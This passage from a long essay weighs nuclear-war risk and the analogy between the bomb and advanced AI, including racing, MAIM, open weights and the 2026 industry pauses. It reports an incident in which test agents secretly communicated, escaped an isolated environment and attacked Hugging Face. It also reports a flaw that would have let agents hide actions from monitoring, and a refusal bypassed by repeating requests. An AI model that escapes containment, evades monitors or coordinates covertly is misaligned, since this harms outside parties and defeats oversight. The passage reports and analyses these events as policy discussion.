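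These figures depend heavily on how much soot reaches the stratosphere. Reisner and colleagues (2018), at Los Alamos, simulated a nuclear fire in an American suburb and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, so an exchange of 100 weapons would barely change the climate. Supporters of the nuclear winter hypothesis replied that a suburb with widely spaced houses contains far less to burn than a dense Indian or Pakistani city. The famine estimates also assume that farmers don't switch to hardier crops. Farmers would certainly try, but they would have little fuel, fertilizer or trade.

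In 2025 the US National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, a study that Congress had requested. Its committee traced the effects from the choice of targets through fires, smoke and climate to harvests, and found large uncertainties at every step. It recommended that research groups run the same scenarios through different models, and it didn't endorse a single death toll. The reasonable conclusion is that a large nuclear war would probably kill hundreds of millions of people and might kill billions. Scouras thinks there is no credible scenario in which it would kill everyone.

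### What survival proves

The absence of nuclear war so far is weaker evidence of a low risk than people often suggest. Two nuclear powers have existed for 77 years. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year all that time, the chance of getting this far without one would have been 46 per cent. If it had been 0.1 per cent, the chance would have been 93 per cent. Someone who began by thinking these two rates equally likely should now put the higher one at about one in three. The record is strong evidence only against a constant risk above about 4 per cent a year.

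Some philosophers think we can learn even less from it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people will tend to underestimate how common disasters that kill everyone are, because nobody is left to record them. The paper is mainly about natural threats such as asteroid impacts, but the same reasoning applies to a nuclear war that nobody survived.

An example from the philosopher John Leslie suggests that our survival is evidence that the world is safe, even though only survivors can observe it. If fifty marksmen fire at a condemned man and all of them miss, he has good reason to think they missed on purpose, because his survival is far more likely if they meant to spare him. That holds even though he couldn't have wondered about it if they had hit him. Survival is likewise more likely in a safe world than in a dangerous one. Philosophers still argue about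 such cases, because some hold that an observation can't count as evidence if the observer could not have observed anything else.

The dispute matters less for nuclear war than it seems to. Even the worst case in the famine study would leave around a billion people alive, and they would know there had been a war, so people could observe a history with a nuclear war in it. Smaller disasters would leave even more people to observe them. If the weapons had been under very poor control since 1945, we might expect at least one accidental nuclear explosion or battlefield use by now, and there has been neither. That is modest evidence that the safeguards are better than the most alarming stories suggest, though a world can avoid small nuclear disasters and still be at risk of a large one.

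### How much peace would pay for the risk

The simpler of two ways to judge whether the bomb has made the world worse than if no state had built one is to count only what has happened so far. At Clauset's rate of one war like the Second World War every 161 years, with about 80 million deaths each, war would kill roughly 500,000 people a year on average, or 40 million over 81 years. The bombings and fallout have killed about 2.6 million people, using the highest estimate for fallout. If the bomb prevented even 7 per cent of those expected war deaths, without causing as many elsewhere through proxy wars, it has saved lives so far.

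That calculation treats the risk of nuclear war as free because we happened to survive it. To count the risk, we have to compare the deaths that deterrence prevents in an average year with the annual risk of nuclear war multiplied by the deaths it would cause. The bomb comes out ahead only if the risk is below the figure in this table:

| Deaths in a nuclear war | If deterrence saves 250,000 a year | If it saves 500,000 a year | If it saves 2.2 million a year |
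|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2.5% | 5% | 22% |
| 100 million | 0.25% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| 360 million | 0.07% | 0.14% | 0.6% |
| 5 billion | 0.005% | 0.01% | 0.04% |

The middle column assumes that deterrence prevents every war on the scale of the Second World War, and the column before it assumes that deterrence prevents half of them. The last column takes its normal rate of war deaths from the first 45 years of the twentieth century, when two world wars killed 100 million people. If Mueller is right that the bomb prevented no wars, any risk from it is too high.

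If deterrence saves 500,000 lives a year and a nuclear war would kill 360 million people, the bomb saves lives on balance only if the annual risk of war is below about 0.14 per cent. The experts' median estimate of 0.24 per cent is above that threshold, and the superforecasters' 0.05 per cent is below it. Both estimates are low enough if a war would kill 100 million people, but too high if it would kill 5 billion. Either group's answer about whether the bomb saves lives on balance can therefore change even if its estimate of the risk of war stays the same.

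The forecasters were asked about any catastrophe that killed more than 10 million people, so we shouldn't assume the worst one every time. If nine out of ten such wars kill 50 million people and the tenth kills 5 billion, the average is 545 million deaths and the break-even risk is about 0.09 per cent, which is again between the two groups' forecasts. More than nine-tenths of the expected deaths come from the one war in ten that causes a global famine. The dispute over soot therefore affects the verdict at least as much as the dispute over deterrence.

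The Cold War looks worse than the present on this reckoning. Suppose a war over Cuba would have killed 200 million people. On Kennedy's odds, the expected death toll from that one crisis was between 67 and 100 million, more than the 40 million lives that deterrence could have saved in 81 years at Clauset's rate. On Bundy's odds, it was at most 2 million. Kennedy may have been thinking of any war with the Soviets, including one that stayed conventional, which would lower the toll implied by his odds. But anyone who thinks he was even half right should conclude that building the bomb was a bad gamble that turned out well by luck.

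The bomb has probably saved lives so far, but it was probably still a bad risk to take. Both judgements are uncertain. The first is stronger if great-power wars would have been as common after 1945 as before without the bomb, and the second is stronger if nuclear winter is real. Governments cannot simply keep the benefit and remove the danger. Scouras warns that smaller arsenals would make a nuclear war less destructive but might also make one more likely, because leaders would fear it less.

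The balance of harm and benefit could still change, and the arrangements that limited the danger have weakened. New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian strategic weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. The Republic of Agora (2025) warned that its end would leave the two largest nuclear powers without any arms reduction treaty. The treaty permitted only one extension, used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. China's arsenal is also growing, so a treaty between two countries would no longer cover all the main rivals. The forecasts by Williams and colleagues predate the expiry, though many of the participants must have expected it.

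The same experts thought that governments could reduce the risk considerably without giving up any warheads. The median expert expected the risk of catastrophe to fall by a quarter if a crisis communications network that could survive an attack linked the leaders of all the nuclear states. Reviews of each country's safeguards against accidental or mistaken use were expected to cut the risk by a fifth, and a package of six such measures by half. Halving the experts' estimate of 0.24 per cent would bring it below the break-even point for a war that killed 360 million people. The experts gave the network, one of the two most popular measures, a 15 per cent chance of being built.

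## How the comparison with the bomb has been applied to AI

Advanced AI has no long track record, so people who want to judge it often turn to the 81 years of evidence about the bomb. The comparison became common in 2023, when hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Elon Musk called AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed an AI counterpart of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, compared AI with nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons when he suggested a counterpart of the American agency that regulates nuclear power stations.

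### Nuclear lessons for AI

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. She searched academic databases, preprints and the web for works in English that were mainly about AI but drew explicitly on the nuclear case. She left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations. Those rules make sense for a collection of lessons, but they probably excluded some of the analogy's harshest critics, since anyone who thinks the comparison is worthless has little reason to study arms control treaties.

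Some of these works cover the period from the discovery of fission to the first attempts at international control. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, describes how much Soviet spies learned from Los Alamos. He concludes that AI developers shouldn't put off safety research until they are about to build a very powerful system, because rivals who had stolen the main ideas would be close behind, leaving little time for it. Other works deal with rivalry between states. In a model by Stafford and colleagues, spending on safety can increase the overall risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

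Works on international institutions often discuss an IAEA for AI, and most stress its limits. Inspectors can measure uranium, but software changes quickly and is easy to hide. Mauricio Baker, who studied how states check each other's compliance with nuclear treaties, is more hopeful. He thinks checking compliance might be no harder for AI if inspectors focused on computer chips. The most optimistic works concern safety rules within a country. They borrow nuclear power's requirement that a company show its plant is safe before running it, as well as its special liability laws and reports of near misses.

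Hatz's main finding is that the analogy can be useful even where AI and nuclear technology differ. It gives people a vocabulary for deterrence and stability, examples of policies that failed, and support for bold proposals, since governments once took similar ones seriously. The comparison can also show which nuclear policies wouldn't work for AI. IAEA-style inspection, for example, might fail because software isn't like uranium. This is convincing as advice to people who design policies. But anyone who argues that AI makes the world worse *because* it is like the bomb is using the comparison as evidence. The differences then matter, and so does the fact that the evidence comes from a single case that nobody can rerun.

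### A bomb that nobody controls

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think superhuman AI would be far worse than a bomb because its owner could not control it. Developers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it does well on their tests. They don't write its goals into it, so its goals may differ from the ones they wanted. A system much more capable than people could pursue those goals in ways that nobody could stop. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book treats loss of control as the default outcome of building such a system. Lawfare quotes the book's thesis that "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" if anyone builds one with anything like current methods.

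Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people could solve the problem by trial and error, given enough attempts, as Steven Adler stresses in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Early aviators jumped off hills, and though some died, the survivors built better machines. But with superintelligence, the first serious failure might leave nobody to try again.

A government that owns a bomb can store it, threaten people with it or dismantle it. The government accepts a risk in exchange for power, and deterrence depends on that exchange. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the builder of a superintelligence would take the risk without gaining the power. Truman could reasonably hope that an American hydrogen bomb would protect Americans from a Soviet one. An American superintelligence that nobody controlled would not protect anyone from a Chinese one, so a rival's progress would be a reason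 to stop the rival rather than to build faster.

By writing "will" in their thesis, they claim more than anyone can know. The argument depends on several steps, including that developers can build such a system with current methods, that its aims will be badly wrong, that nobody will notice in time and that it will be able to overcome every defence. If each of these four were 80 per cent likely, given the ones before, all four together would be about 41 per cent likely. But the case that AI is a bad bet requires much less than certainty. A 1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people means 80 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War.

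### AI as a strategic technology

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology, all of which can serve useful purposes and cause mass destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI at the time. They recommend deterrence between the great powers, nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, and investment to keep one's own country competitive.

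Hendrycks and colleagues base their version of deterrence on what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI takes over AI research completely. Suppose a developer has an AI that does research as well as the best people and a hundred times as fast, and runs 10,000 copies of it. Even if this only made progress ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. A country that started this might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone. If it kept control, it might find ways to locate every enemy submarine or shoot down every missile, and its rivals would be at its mercy. Either way, the rivals have a reason to sabotage the project first, by hacking it or, as a last resort, bombing its data centres. Governments that understand this should not start. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

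They prefer this stand-off to a voluntary moratorium or an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They think a moratorium would fail because armed forces want the dangerous capabilities that were supposed to trigger it, and nobody could check whether the other side had stopped. A Manhattan Project, they argue, would be visible from space and easy to attack, and China would not wait for it to succeed. To make the stand-off safer, they suggest building data centres far from cities, letting rivals see what goes on in them, and agreeing in advance how a dispute would escalate.

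MAIM borrows its name from mutual assured destruction. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to punish an attack that everyone would notice, whereas under MAIM they threaten to attack before any harm has happened, based on a guess about how far a rival has got. The closest nuclear precedent is the preventive strike, and its history is not encouraging. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Bertrand Russell once proposed a preventive attack on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither happened, and the Soviet Union and China both built large arsenals. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges, but it delayed Iran's nuclear programme without ending it.

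Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find further weaknesses in MAIM. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let people train powerful systems without huge data centres, so sabotage can only delay them. If companies learn to keep hackers out, only the threat of missiles remains, and firing missiles at a nuclear power's data centre could start a nuclear war. MAIM would also restrain leaders only if they already believed in it. Hendrycks and colleagues are probably right that states would be tempted to sabotage rivals' AI projects, but the resulting situation looks more like the unstable world in which Bostrom imagined two peaceful governments going to war out of fear than like the comparatively stable stand-off of the later Cold War.

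### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think most of these arguments use the wrong comparison. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they set military AI aside and argue that nuclear power is a better comparison for accidents with civilian AI. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but did not race to build reactors carelessly, because a country's unsafe reactors would mostly harm its own people. In many countries the public objected so strongly that nuclear power never reached its potential.

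Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a system with disastrous aims would ever get the chance to act on them. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ignored traffic laws or stole, they argue, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. Organizations give important jobs only to systems that have already proved themselves in less important ones. A deceptive system could behave well until it had enough power to pursue its real aims, and they accept that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard this as an engineering problem and say that better AI will also help to detect deception.

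They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes disaster by pursuing aims its developers didn't intend, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero. The risk from the asteroid YR4 was similar. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was always going to either hit or miss, and more measurements settled which. The risk of nuclear war is different, because no amount of observation now will reveal whether a war will start in ten years.

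The distinction is useful, but it supports caution more than they suggest. If there is a one in ten chance that the danger is real, and a real danger carries a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, the overall chance is 2 per cent. A planner who had to decide today should treat that much like any other 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject these numbers because there are no similar past events from which to estimate them. But waiting has option value because research can settle the doubt. The astronomers had nothing to lose by waiting for better measurements, whereas AI developers who keep building while the research continues are taking the risk before they know whether the danger is real, unless each step is easy to reverse.

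Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, a policy of preparing society to withstand harm from any source. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences whether or not the customer used AI to design them. Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation because the knowledge is already widespread and because the policy concentrates AI in a few companies, so that one flaw or theft could affect everybody. Similarly, computer worms spread easily in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

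The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's view of AI's economic effects but thinks its dangers are abnormal, because new abilities surprise even the developers. He thinks this justifies restrictions on what companies release. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they reply that the US government once restricted encryption software similarly and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The government later gave up, and online shopping and banking came to depend on encryption. Kapoor and Narayanan don't object to modest measures, such as testing models before release to give defenders more time.

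The history of encryption is a good warning against panic, but its worst outcome was never the end of civilization. Resilience works against harms people can recover from, and it should be the first choice for those. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some measures they favour, such as encouraging companies to release models openly, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course, but governments could not recall the copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

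### The case for racing and the case against it

Hendrycks and colleagues want no country to win outright, but many people in government and the AI industry think their own side must win. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, holds this view and is also greatly alarmed by the technology itself. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warned that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might not be mature enough to use it, according to Fortune (2026). In a passage that Lockwood reproduces, he wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successors. The same month, he compared letting Nvidia supply AI chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026). Selling uranium would have been a closer comparison, since chips are an ingredient with many ordinary uses.

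In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which, as the news agency ANI reported, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of progress and global cooperation. Wanting a lead is compatible with wanting to slow down if the purpose of the lead is to allow time for caution. A country two years ahead can slow down for a year and still be ahead, which a two-month lead wouldn't allow. But this works only if the leader is willing to give up some of its lead, and the United States kept hurrying in 1945 when it had no competitor in sight.

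The US government has talked mainly about winning the AI race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent people at every kind of thinking. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race. In late September 2026 President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News and the Associated Press. But he had just agreed with President Xi to set up a channel for AI safety, and three days later he signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors.

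Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum trace the case for racing to four assumptions. AGI is possible soon, whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, it matters enormously who that is, and a rival is racing or soon will be. They express the choice in points, which show only which outcomes a country would prefer, and change the points as their argument proceeds:

| What a country gets | Neither races | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
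|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubting that the winner can dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

On the supporters' figures, a country should race whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign racing a lower value because they see at least five separate ways AI could cause a catastrophe. An AI might seize power, someone might misuse an obedient one, a rival might start a war to avoid losing, a series of smaller shocks might add up to a collapse, or people might hand over control bit by bit. Making AI obedient directly addresses only the first of these. A race also leaves less time for research. If development goes twice as fast, engineers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it.

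A small lead in an AI race may not be enough to dominate anyone, which would make winning less valuable. Rivals can steal a finished model, and a country that fears total defeat can attack a data centre. A very fast burst of progress might produce a bigger lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control and so win nothing.

Even in their final row, a country that couldn't influence its rival would have nothing to lose by racing, because racing no longer gains anything if the rival holds back but still gains a point if the rival races. The argument against racing therefore depends on the claim that restraint makes a rival less likely to race. If the rival will certainly race when the country does, holding back is better on the final row's figures if it brings the chance that the rival races below two in three. On the supporters' own figures, it has to bring that chance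 below one in three.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think restraint can have that much influence, especially with inspections and penalties. They cite research from 2025 that found no sign, in China's public statements or its spending, that it was racing to build AGI. If it was not, Americans who raced out of fear of China could create the rival they feared. The history of the bomb offers support for both sides. Germany was not close to a bomb when the Americans were racing it, but Sakharov thought Stalin would have built a hydrogen bomb whatever Truman did. It would be reckless to assume that China is like either of them without trying to find out. The figures also depend heavily on the danger of losing control. Yudkowsky and Soares would give the same disastrous score to every outcome in which somebody builds a superintelligence, so nobody would gain by winning the race.

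### Which differences matter

Critics of the comparison with the bomb can list many differences, but some of these don't affect whether AI is a Pandora's jar. The Pandora's jar argument depends on four conditions: people can't take back the knowledge, they can't recover from the worst outcome, the harm comes faster than they can respond, and many people are able to cause it. The bomb fits the last condition badly because so few states can make one. A difference between AI and the bomb may therefore make AI a better example of the argument.

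The bomb is a weapon, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses in almost every industry. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that this is a basic flaw in the analogy, which draws attention to weapons and away from prosperity. The difference weakens the conclusion that AI makes the world worse, because there is far more good to set against the harm, but it also makes the harmful part harder to refuse. A country can run reactors and promise not to enrich uranium, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists points out that no such line separates peaceful AI from harmful AI. A system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. General use leads to lock-in too. A country could scrap its warheads and still have electricity, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect businesses and armies to rely on AI until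 switching it off would cut off people's livelihoods.

A leading AI system needs large numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make, just as a bomb needs fissile material. Chips limit who can train such a system, which is why both Amodei and Hendrycks want to control them. But chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect than uranium, and a finished model is a file. Hatz reports that even leading supporters of chip controls see no nuclear parallel to the release of a trained model. Anyone who copies the file benefits from the skill that went into it without having to learn that skill. Soviet scientists took years to copy the bomb even with Fuchs's description, whereas a copied model immediately works as well as the original. Kapoor and Narayanan think rivals can match the best systems within months, and they see this as a reason to give up on nonproliferation. It is also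 a reason to think that AI fits the argument better than the bomb does, both in permanence and in the number of people who could do harm. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) finds that AI is close to nuclear technology in its irreversible, worldwide consequences and differs mainly in how quickly and cheaply it spreads.

After Hiroshima, everyone knew what an atomic bomb could do, but experts still dispute whether AI could cause anything comparable. An online list, *10 obvious reasons that the danger from AGI is way more serious*, points out that physicists understood their invention much better than AI researchers understand theirs. The physicists could calculate the risk of igniting the atmosphere, for example, and according to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. Nobody knows how to calculate such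 a risk for AI, and Hendrycks and colleagues fear that rival governments might accept one above 10 per cent.

A danger can be real before anyone has demonstrated it, so the Pandora argument needs only some reason to believe in the danger. That reason is weaker for AI than for the bomb. But even Hiroshima didn't show the worst that nuclear weapons might do. Scientists first described nuclear winter in the early 1980s, when there were already tens of thousands of warheads. If the most serious harm from AI is equally hard to foresee, people may learn of it only when the technology is already widespread.

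*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's security centre CISAC, also uses nuclear winter as a comparison, but to suggest that harm from AI could be gradual. It warns that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. Slow harm would weaken the Pandora argument considerably, because people could notice it and respond, unless the harm also made them so dependent on AI that they couldn't withdraw by the time they wanted to. But an intelligence recursion would be fast, and so would an attack with a germ that AI had helped to design. Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest evidence for slow change is about how long businesses take to adopt new tools, and they concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for businesses to adopt them.

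The US government started, paid for and controlled the Manhattan Project, while private companies are building AI. Mint considers this the most important fact about the two projects and calls them "polar opposites". It matters less to the Pandora argument, which would apply to a dangerous invention whoever made it. Private development means that there are more developers, so one company's refusal changes less, and that some of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. But a government can regulate its own companies, while the US government had no such power over Stalin. Narayanan and Kapoor list several industries, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking, in which companies competed by neglecting safety until governments intervened. If the most dangerous race is between companies in one country, it is easier to stop than the nuclear arms race was.

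An AI agent can also choose its own next step, whereas a warhead does nothing until somebody fires it, which is why it mattered so much that Petrov was on duty in 1983. Cho, an editor at the South Korean newspaper JoongAng Ilbo, compares Oppenheimer's remorse with an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment supposedly cut off from the internet. The agents communicated secretly, found a way out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to do this; they were looking for answers to the tasks they had been set. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hostile actions in four and a half days.

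This incident undermines the defence that technologies are neutral because they affect the world only through the people who use them. The testers meant no harm, but the agents still attacked an outside company. It also suggests that counting the apocalyptic residual could understate the risk, because a disaster might not require even one person in a million to want it. The incident is much weaker evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's full claim, because the agents were pursuing the tasks people had given them and showed no sign of planning to take over the world. One of Hugging Face's own AI systems noticed the intrusion and raised the alarm, which is the sort of defence that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

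## Whether AI can be withdrawn once it exists

OpenAI was able to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 because it was running them itself. If a stranger had been running a downloaded copy of the same model on a private computer, OpenAI could not have stopped it. Whether people can withdraw AI therefore depends on what they want to withdraw, which might be the published methods, a trained model, an online service, the effects of a system's past actions, or the habits of people who rely on AI.

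### What people could take back

Nobody can withdraw the published methods. The basic design of today's language models has been public since 2017, and thousands of engineers know how to use it. Governments could still make the methods hard to apply, because training a leading model takes huge numbers of chips. But new methods can improve existing models. *GLM-5.3*, the Chinese company Z.ai's description of its model of that name, reports that the model was built from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from later stages of training. Anyone with enough skill and chips can improve a model they already have in the same way, so a ban on new base models would not hold AI at its present level.

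A trained model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that developers adjust during training. If a company keeps the weights private and nobody steals them, it can delete every copy. If it releases them as *open weights*, anybody can download, run, alter and share the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that a company running a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it permanently loses these powers over every copy that other people hold.

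A company can train an open model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often train the refusals away. AISI's testers got past the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals of hacking tasks without retraining it, by repeating the request a few times. The permanence of open models also attracts honest users. A hospital that builds on one can keep its patients' data on its own machines, and no supplier can change the model or switch it off.

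Switching off a hosted model is easy, as Anthropic showed in June 2026. The US government restricted access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to US citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. One day later, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 had similar abilities to two other leading American models for as little as a quarter of the cost. The timing may have been a coincidence, but customers who lost Fable 5 could quickly find a fairly good replacement that nobody could switch off.

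Stopping a system doesn't undo what it has already done, and somebody has to notice a problem before they can stop it. After the July incident, OpenAI began to review its agents' activity. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The outside groups METR and Redwood Research also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had checked the repairs.

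Withdrawing a single AI model does little lasting damage, and achieves little, because a company that writes its software with one model can usually switch to another within days. Withdrawing all of them would be much harder once firms had reorganized their work around AI and stopped training people to do it. Manheim described the same lock-in on farms that no longer keep oxen. This lock-in is not yet complete anywhere, since most firms and public services ran without these models a few years ago and still employ people who remember how, though that becomes less true each year.

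### How long a dangerous ability stays closed

A company can withdraw only the models it controls, so it matters how soon open models catch up with closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its index, which combines many tests, the gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, so open models were not clearly catching up in general ability.

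AISI tested models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran the models on a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. Overall, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

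Epoch AI's later estimate for hacking, in October, was six to seven months, according to its *Open-weight models*. The two organisations used different tests, so the higher figure doesn't show that the gap widened. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it was released, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. Public tests may also overstate open models' abilities, because developers can tune a model to do well on them.

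All these estimates imply that an ability first seen in a closed model reaches open models, which nobody can recall, in less than a year. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so if its hacking ability takes six or seven months to reach open models, they will have it by March or April 2027. This is an extrapolation, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

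An ability also spreads because it gets cheaper. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, cost 28 cents, on tasks that both could solve every time. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and the real cost of running an open model may differ. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a good home computer matched the best models from a year or less earlier. A government that restricts a model to limit who has its abilities therefore gains time, which it has to use to strengthen defences.

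### Whether AI has made mass harm easy

AI has made some kinds of skilled hacking much easier. The developers of the web browser Firefox publish security fixes in its code before all users have received the update, and a published fix can reveal the flaw it corrects. In an experiment Epoch AI reported in October 2026, GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, used such fixes to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. Each attack would need only one click from the victim.

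The developers seem to have been surprised. Z.ai wrote that GLM-5.3's hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected", and it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early signs that Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking, which roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI confirmed this in September and released Astra with its most advanced hacking abilities restricted. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic both require organizations to register before using the models best at such attacks.

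Breaking into computers is still a long way from killing millions of people. AISI's simulated network had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms, and GLM-5.2 still stalled after about a third of the steps. An attacker who wanted mass deaths would have to disable power, water or hospitals in many places and keep them disabled while people tried to repair them. Defenders can also use these models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* recounts how Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, thinks the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article replies that criminals can change their methods in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its own.

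Biology is the more worrying route to mass death, because a germ can spread by itself. The best experiment so far found that AI had little effect. In a trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone while attempting laboratory tasks like those needed to produce a virus. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the other group, a difference well within what chance would produce. The result supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's view that much practical skill is tacit, so a beginner may still kill the cells in a dish after a chatbot has explained how to keep them alive.

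The trial can't settle the question, partly because it was small for such a rare outcome. Only four people in one group and five in the other succeeded. If AI had doubled a novice's chance of success, a trial of this size would probably have failed to detect it. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. Combining the results across tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from somewhat less likely to more than twice as likely.

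The other difficulty is that the participants used models from mid-2025. OpenAI's o3, then one of the leading models, scores about 147 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores 158, and Kimi K2.6, an open model from the same month, scores almost 152. Anyone can now download a model with a higher general score than o3, and its developer can't monitor what they ask it. A general score is weak evidence of how well a model helps with laboratory work, so newer models may not be much better at it, but only another trial could show whether they are. The trial also didn't test whether AI helps trained biologists, who already have the practical skill that novices lack.

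The evidence therefore shows that abilities can arrive before developers expect them and that the apocalyptic residual will be able to afford more each year, but not that AI has become Bostrom's easy bomb. Anyone deciding whether to release a model's weights has to consider what people will later learn to do with it, because discoveries can make the model more dangerous after it can no longer be withdrawn.

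### What the pauses of 2026 stopped

AI companies stopped or delayed some of their own work several times in the second half of 2026, though many people in the industry had said for years that competition made this impossible.

| Developer | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks |
| Z.ai, August | Release of GLM-5.3's weights | Two weeks |
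| Anthropic, August | Some reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled; a successor followed after seven weeks |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next leading model | At least six weeks |

(Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for successful attempts at tasks.)

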